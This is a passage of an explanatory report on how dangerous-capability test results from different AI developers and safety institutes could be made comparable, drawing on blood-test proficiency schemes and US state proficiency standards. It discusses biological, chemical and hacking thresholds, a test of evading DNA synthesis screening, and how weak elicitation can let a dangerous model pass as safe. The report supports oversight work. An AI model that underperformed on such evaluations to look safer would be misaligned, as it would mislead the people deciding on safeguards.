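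| Laboratory | Result | z if the standard deviation is 2 | z if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 55 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 43 | −3.5 | −1.4 |

The third laboratory fails with the smaller standard deviation and passes with the larger one. If the organiser bases the standard deviation on the actual spread of the results, a field with poor agreement will look satisfactory, so it is better to base it on how much error doctors can tolerate.

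What a z score shows also depends on where the assigned value comes from. The score shows whether a laboratory is right if the value comes from a reference method, but only whether the laboratory agrees with the others if the value is the average of the participants' results. In the second case, if most instruments read 54 for a sample whose true value is 50, an accurate laboratory can get a z score of −2.

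The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency testing schemes, including their competence and impartiality. A second standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics, such as how to choose the assigned value and the standard deviation.

The samples must also be commutable, meaning that test methods respond to them as they do to patients' samples. Otherwise, a laboratory may fail because of a problem that would not occur when testing patients. A German scheme has used commutable whole blood for HbA1c since 2015. *Quality assessment of glucose measurement with regard to epidemiology and clinical management* found that the scatter of z scores fell significantly between 2015 and 2022 for two of three types of method.

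### What corresponds to a blood sample in AI testing

In hazard testing, the reference model R corresponds to the shared sample, and a developer's suite, with its tools, budget and grading, corresponds to the method. The new models that officials want to compare correspond to the patients' samples.

R is commutable for suites A and B if the difference in difficulty between them is about the same for R as for the new models. In the earlier example, suite B was one logit harder than suite A for R. To check this, a tester could run four new models on both suites. If B is harder for them by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 logits, R fits the pattern. Another candidate for which B is two logits harder does not fit, and using it as the reference would make any model tested only on B look too capable.

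The candidate might fail because its developer trained it on tasks like those in A, or because the retraining that stopped it from refusing also changed its skills. Such a model is like the cultured virus, which is easy to supply but may behave differently from what testers want to measure. With only 50 tasks in each suite, chance alone gives each difference a standard error of about 0.4 logits, so the check would detect only a large departure.

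The check also requires running some new models on both private suites, which developers hope to avoid by using R. They might accept this for a few models if R could then link the suites for many later ones. But a reference model that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. Blood laboratories face a similar problem when a reference material runs out. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) covers how to check the replacement.

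No reference model can make results from two suites comparable if the suites test different skills. If one laboratory measured glucose and another cholesterol, sending them the same blood would not make their results interchangeable.

A public body could provide something like a reference laboratory. In July 2026, the US agency NIST launched a programme that tests models on secret data, using common metrics and scoring. Organisations can submit models or datasets, MeriTalk reports in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme is not yet a reference for weapons or hacking tests.

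### The joint tests run by AI safety institutes

The closest equivalent to proficiency testing in AI is a series of exercises by an international network of government institutes. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, including the UK's AISI.

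In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

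The institutes had documented their settings, but they found the cause of the difference in their scores only after sharing code and output logs and reading the model's answers together. They had used different limits on answer length and different software for extracting the final answer. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. If the American result were the assigned value and the permitted standard deviation were one percentage point, Singapore's z score would have gone from −6.5 to −0.2.

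On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompts and scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Debugging could not remove this gap, because the institutes had chosen to put different amounts of effort into getting the best performance from the model. To remove it, they would first have to agree on how much prompt-writing the test should allow.

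Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise in early 2025. It studied whether results change with the language of the test (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

The third exercise covered AI agents and had two parts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Singapore tested two models on fraud and the leaking of private information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results, and two other models also graded them. These grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

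In the second part, on hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They all started with ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same tools and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else, and Cybench was much harder for both models. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures reduced success for only one model, which is Model E in the report's statistical analysis but Model F in its summary of key findings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. In AISI's later study, newer models improved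 substantially with larger token budgets, so this result may apply only to weaker models.

These findings weaken the case that standard procedures will make private hazard results comparable. The institutes varied many of the details that a reporting standard covers, and most affected the results less than the tasks did. Two developers with private suites use different tasks. The evidence is limited, however, because the hacking exercise used only two models and two benchmarks, and the alternative prompts and tools were not very different from the originals.

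The exercises also differ from proficiency testing in who does the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found from the published record that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Several others ran tests of their own, but there is no record of Canada or Kenya doing so in any exercise. An institute that only translates tasks or grades answers doesn't find out whether its own test set-up would give the same result as the others'.

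Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of how agents leak data during ordinary use. In July 2026 the whole network completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Does dangerous capability exist apart from the test?

How far developers can follow the HbA1c example depends on whether dangerous capability exists independently of any method, like the IFCC value, or is defined by a method, like the NGSP value.

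There is a good case for the first view. A given novice either could or could not produce a virus with a model's help, even if nobody may ethically run the experiment to find out. If one suite implies that the novice would succeed and another implies that the novice would fail, one of them is wrong. Glucose was attached to haemoglobin long before laboratories could measure it, and a model's ability to help an attacker may likewise exist before anyone has a good test for it.

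The argument for the second view is that nobody has identified a hazard-test equivalent of the molecule that a blood test measures. How dangerous a model is depends on the attacker's training, the weapon, the time available and the computing budget, and developers make different assumptions about these in their safety policies. AISI's work on token budgets showed that a model's success rate depends on the budget, so there is no single true rate.

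Each argument is right about a different quantity. The chance that a particular kind of person completes a particular attack with a particular model, budget and deadline doesn't depend on any test. "Dangerous capability" without those details is not a single quantity, and a score on a private test suite is defined by the suite's mix of tasks. Published hazard results are therefore defined by the tests that produced them, even when the developer's real concern is a quantity that doesn't depend on a test.

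Developers could still make their results comparable, as NGSP did with a scale defined by an old and imperfect method. They could agree on one suite and procedure as the reference and calibrate their own suites to it, provided that the suites tested the same skills. But NGSP chose its method because the 1993 trial had linked that method's results to patients' complications. Hazard testing has no equivalent trial. The closest substitute is a study of how much a model helps people with a harmless version of a dangerous task. Without such evidence, a shared scale could show that one model scores higher than another, but not how much more harm it could help someone do.

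## Whether different test sets put a model on the same side of a danger threshold

An official deciding on safeguards may not need a common scale. If two developers' tests can each show reliably whether a model is above a capability threshold, it doesn't matter that a score of 73% reflects more ability on one suite than on the other. For some models, reliable threshold results are easier to achieve than a common scale.

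### How to measure agreement

Classification consistency is how often two tests put the same subjects in the same category. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of models that both tests place on the same side of the threshold. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if the tests were unrelated but each still placed its observed share of models above the threshold. Kappa is 1 when the tests always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

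Suppose many models take two test suites, their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and each suite's cut score is its median. The suites then put a share of 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80%, of the models on the same side of the cut, and disagree on about one in five despite the high correlation. Unrelated suites would agree on half the models, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.795 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.59.

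The table shows what happens when the cut is higher and fewer models exceed it.

| Models above the cut on each suite | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Chance that a model above one cut is above the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.59 | 80% |
| 20% | 86% | 68% | 0.56 | 65% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 0.37 | 38% |

Raw agreement rises to 99%, although the suites are no more closely related than before. Nearly all of that agreement is about models far below the threshold. When one suite flags a model as dangerous, the other usually doesn't. If both suites placed every model below the threshold, raw agreement would be 100%, but kappa would be undefined (0/0), and we could not tell from those results whether the suites would agree about a dangerous model.

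### One threshold, two cut scores

Two test suites are more likely to put a model on the same side of the threshold the further its true ability is from that threshold. Suppose each suite estimates ability with a standard error of 0.4 logits, and the errors are independent. If a model's true ability is 1.2 logits above the threshold, both suites will place it above the threshold more than 99% of the time. If it is only 0.2 logits above, the suites will agree 57% of the time.

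These figures assume that the two cut scores mark the same level of ability. Diabetes clinics can use a different cut-off on each HbA1c scale because laboratories have linked the two scales. Hazard suites would need a similar link, but only at the danger threshold.

Models X and Y both scored 73% on their own suites, but on suite A's scale X has an ability of 1 and Y has an ability of 2. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 1.5 on that scale. The correct cut score is then 82% on suite A and 62% on suite B, because B is one logit harder. If both developers used 70%, they would flag both models, which is a false alarm for X, and if both used 80%, they would flag neither and miss the hazard in Y.

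### What "proficient" means in different states

Such cut scores can be far apart even when they share a name, as they are in US schools. Every state reports how many students are "proficient", but each sets its own standard. Since 2003, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) has periodically worked out where those standards fall on the scale of NAEP, its national survey. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026), the full edition of February 2026, uses results from the 2021–22 school year.

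NCES uses equipercentile linking, the method used for the SAT and ACT tables, within each school that took part in NAEP. If 70% of a school's students met the state's standard and 70% scored 241 or more on NAEP, the standard is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241 in that school. NCES then combines the results from all the state's participating schools.

In fourth-grade reading, state standards for "proficient" ranged from 193 in Virginia to 242 in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. This 49-point range is wider than the 30 points between the start of NAEP's own Basic level, at 208, and its Proficient level, at 238. In 42 of the 50 states studied, "proficient" corresponded only to NAEP Basic. The range had narrowed from 76 points in 2013 to 38 in 2019, then widened again.

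In a group of students whose NAEP scores average 217.5, halfway between the Virginia and Massachusetts standards, with a standard deviation of 35, about 52% would be proficient in Virginia but not in Massachusetts, and kappa would be only about 0.2. This would be true even if both states measured reading perfectly. Yee and Cramer stress that the differences are not evidence that the state tests are deficient, and that NAEP's levels are not necessarily more valid than the states' standards.

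Sharing a test and a standard helps a great deal. Seven states that used the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium's reading test and definition of proficiency had results between 221 and 228. According to NCES, differences between such states can come from chance, teaching, or differences in content between the state test and NAEP.

A standard can also change while its name stays the same. Oklahoma's fourth-grade reading standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 240 in 2022, within NAEP's Proficient range. FutureEd's *The new NAEP scores highlight a standards gap in many states* reports that the share of students rated proficient had risen 24 percentage points by 2024, after the state lowered its standard, and that the state did not mention the change when it released the results. NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, which use a simpler method, put the new standard at the NAEP Basic level.

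NCES could detect these differences because students in every state take NAEP. AI developers have no common test with enough results to check in this way whether one company's "High" is equivalent to another's.

### How developers define their thresholds

Current regulation leaves companies to define their own thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice directs developers to define measurable risk tiers, and California's SB 53 requires them to publish how they define and assess thresholds. The table summarises three developers' biological and chemical thresholds. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are from December 2025, and Anthropic's are from its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

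| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can work alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or (alone) complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel one |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
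| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

The lower thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (which calls its thresholds critical capability levels) cover similar dangers, but a model could be above one and below another. For instance, a model that helped novices create a known agent but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

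The upper thresholds differ more than the lower ones. A model that could operate laboratory equipment and produce a regulated pathogen without human help, but could not generate original ideas, would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold and fall below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

Even identical names for danger levels can be misleading, because developers may define them differently. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that enables novices to create a known threat is rated High.

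Developers also change how they define thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one. An official comparing two classifications therefore needs the date and version of each policy.

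### What recent decisions rested on

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 should count as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic had set the level of performance it would consider notable on each automated test.

| Test | Relevant threshold | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus (two tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
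| Evading DNA synthesis screening | CB-1 | Full marks for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the mark on both parts |
| Predicting whether viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above the mark |

The scores did not settle either decision. On CB-1, the DNA test supported the opposite conclusion from the other tests, and Anthropic plans to drop it because it doubts that high-scoring designs would work in a laboratory. On CB-2, the model passed the mark on every automated test, but Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold, mainly because experts who worked with it found that it offered few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

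One exercise with people gave a more worrying result. Five teams had 16 hours and the model's help to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still spotted some technical problems that the model had missed. This was one scenario with five teams, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons expert.

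Different test sets can put models on the same side of a threshold even when they rank the models differently. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Their order reversed, but both models scored far above the experts' average on both versions.

The CB-1 classification was a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, but Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated as passing it. Anthropic has taken this approach since at least Claude Opus 4, whose *System card* (2025) reported that tests could not rule out a dangerous level of help. The company therefore released that model with stronger safeguards.

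CB-2 has become harder to rule out. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the previous generation, called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5.1 has the same classification as the weaker Opus 5, but Anthropic restricts its use in biology more tightly, a difference that an official who compared only the classifications would miss. The classifications may also become less informative, because Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview.

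Other developers' decisions from 2025 are also hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below even its early-warning line for CBRN weapons, but in hacking the model crossed the early-warning line without reaching the critical capability level. At the time, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no hacking classification to compare with Gemini's.

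### Whether two task sets have classified the same model

None of these reports describes two organisations classifying the same model using separate task sets. The nearest case concerns the threshold for automating AI research. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model is below that threshold. But Anthropic considers the model well below the level of its human researchers, and it is easier for organisations to agree about a model that is far from the threshold.

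In biology, SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-5, but OpenAI decided how to classify the model. For Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but it is based on Anthropic's published evidence and includes no new tests. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, and notes that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts.

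A proper check would require running the same models through two developers' suites and comparing the classifications, with more models than developers usually have. If two suites agreed on eight models out of ten, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement would run from 44% to 97%. The models should also be close to the threshold, since models far from it are easy to classify and would raise the agreement rate without showing much about whether the suites agree on harder cases.

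### Missed hazards and false alarms

When two test suites put a model on different sides of the threshold, the official has to decide whether it would be worse to leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards or to restrict useful work because of a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and it accepts that the filters on the public version block some harmless security work.

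If a missed hazard would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, an official should require safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. On this reasoning, a developer doesn't need proof that a model has crossed a threshold before acting as if it had.

Two test suites may miss a hazard for the same reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a substitute task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task. A model that can do the dangerous task another way may fail the substitute and still be dangerous. Weak elicitation can also make a dangerous model fail a test. The review of Mythos 5.1 raises this concern about the RNA test, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

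Suppose each of two suites flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If the official acts when either suite flags a model, the official misses 4% of dangerous models and restricts 19% of safe ones. If the official acts only when both suites flag it, those figures are 36% and 1%. The first rule is better if missing a dangerous model does much more harm than restricting a safe one. But it would miss more than 4% of dangerous models if both developers used small token budgets, because both suites would probably miss the same ones.

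Precautionary rules also affect how developers test. NCES gives each state standard the highest NAEP level within its margin of error. The District of Columbia and North Carolina both had fourth-grade reading standards equivalent to 233 on the NAEP scale, five points below the Proficient level. The District's standard counted as Proficient because its margin of error was 5.4 points, while North Carolina's counted as Basic because its margin was only 2.8. A similar rule for hazard tests would give the developer of a safe model a reason to test more precisely. Requiring a score clearly above the threshold before calling a model dangerous would instead favour short, imprecise tests.

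If every developer classifies its models as a precaution, their classifications will agree whatever the tests show. So although OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1, this is little evidence that their test suites are consistent. The agreement may be enough for an official who only wants safeguards against novices, but it doesn't help with CB-2 or Critical, where a developer may decide that its model is below the threshold.

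### Panels that set equivalent cut scores

Experts could set matching cut scores for two suites, a form of social moderation. In the Angoff method, a common way to do this, each judge imagines a test-taker who barely meets the standard and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The average of these estimates is the cut score. For a hazard suite, the judges could imagine a model that is barely able to guide a science graduate through a particular laboratory procedure. For models X and Y, an accurate panel would set the cut scores at 82% on suite A and 62% on suite B.

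A larger panel of judges makes the average cut score more precise. If individual judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the average is about 7 points with three judges and about 3 with 15. A 7-point error that put the cut on suite A at 75% instead of 82% would make it 0.4 logits too low. More judges would not correct a mistake they all make, such as underestimating how well models handle reading-heavy tasks.

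Evidence from schools suggests that separate panels can recommend very different cut scores. States usually ask panels of educators to recommend these scores, which officials then adopt or change. The 49-point range in reading standards is probably larger than the disagreement between panels, because the states weren't all trying to set the same standard.

Experts on AI hazards can disagree widely too. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so the median is 3 and the mean is 2. If the threshold were 2.5, a developer using the median would report that the model had crossed it, while one using the mean would report that it had not. Each expert had developed a scenario with the model, so they may have seen different performances rather than applied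 different standards. Asking them all to rate the same transcripts would separate these explanations.

For two private suites, it would be better for one panel to judge both against the same written threshold. The organiser could split the judges at random into two groups and see how closely their cut scores match. The reference model R would provide a further check. Its results put suite B one logit above suite A in difficulty, so the panel's cut scores should also be about one logit apart. If the panel chose 82% for A and 80% for B, it would have overlooked most of that difference, and the organiser could ask the judges to review the tasks again before either developer used the result.
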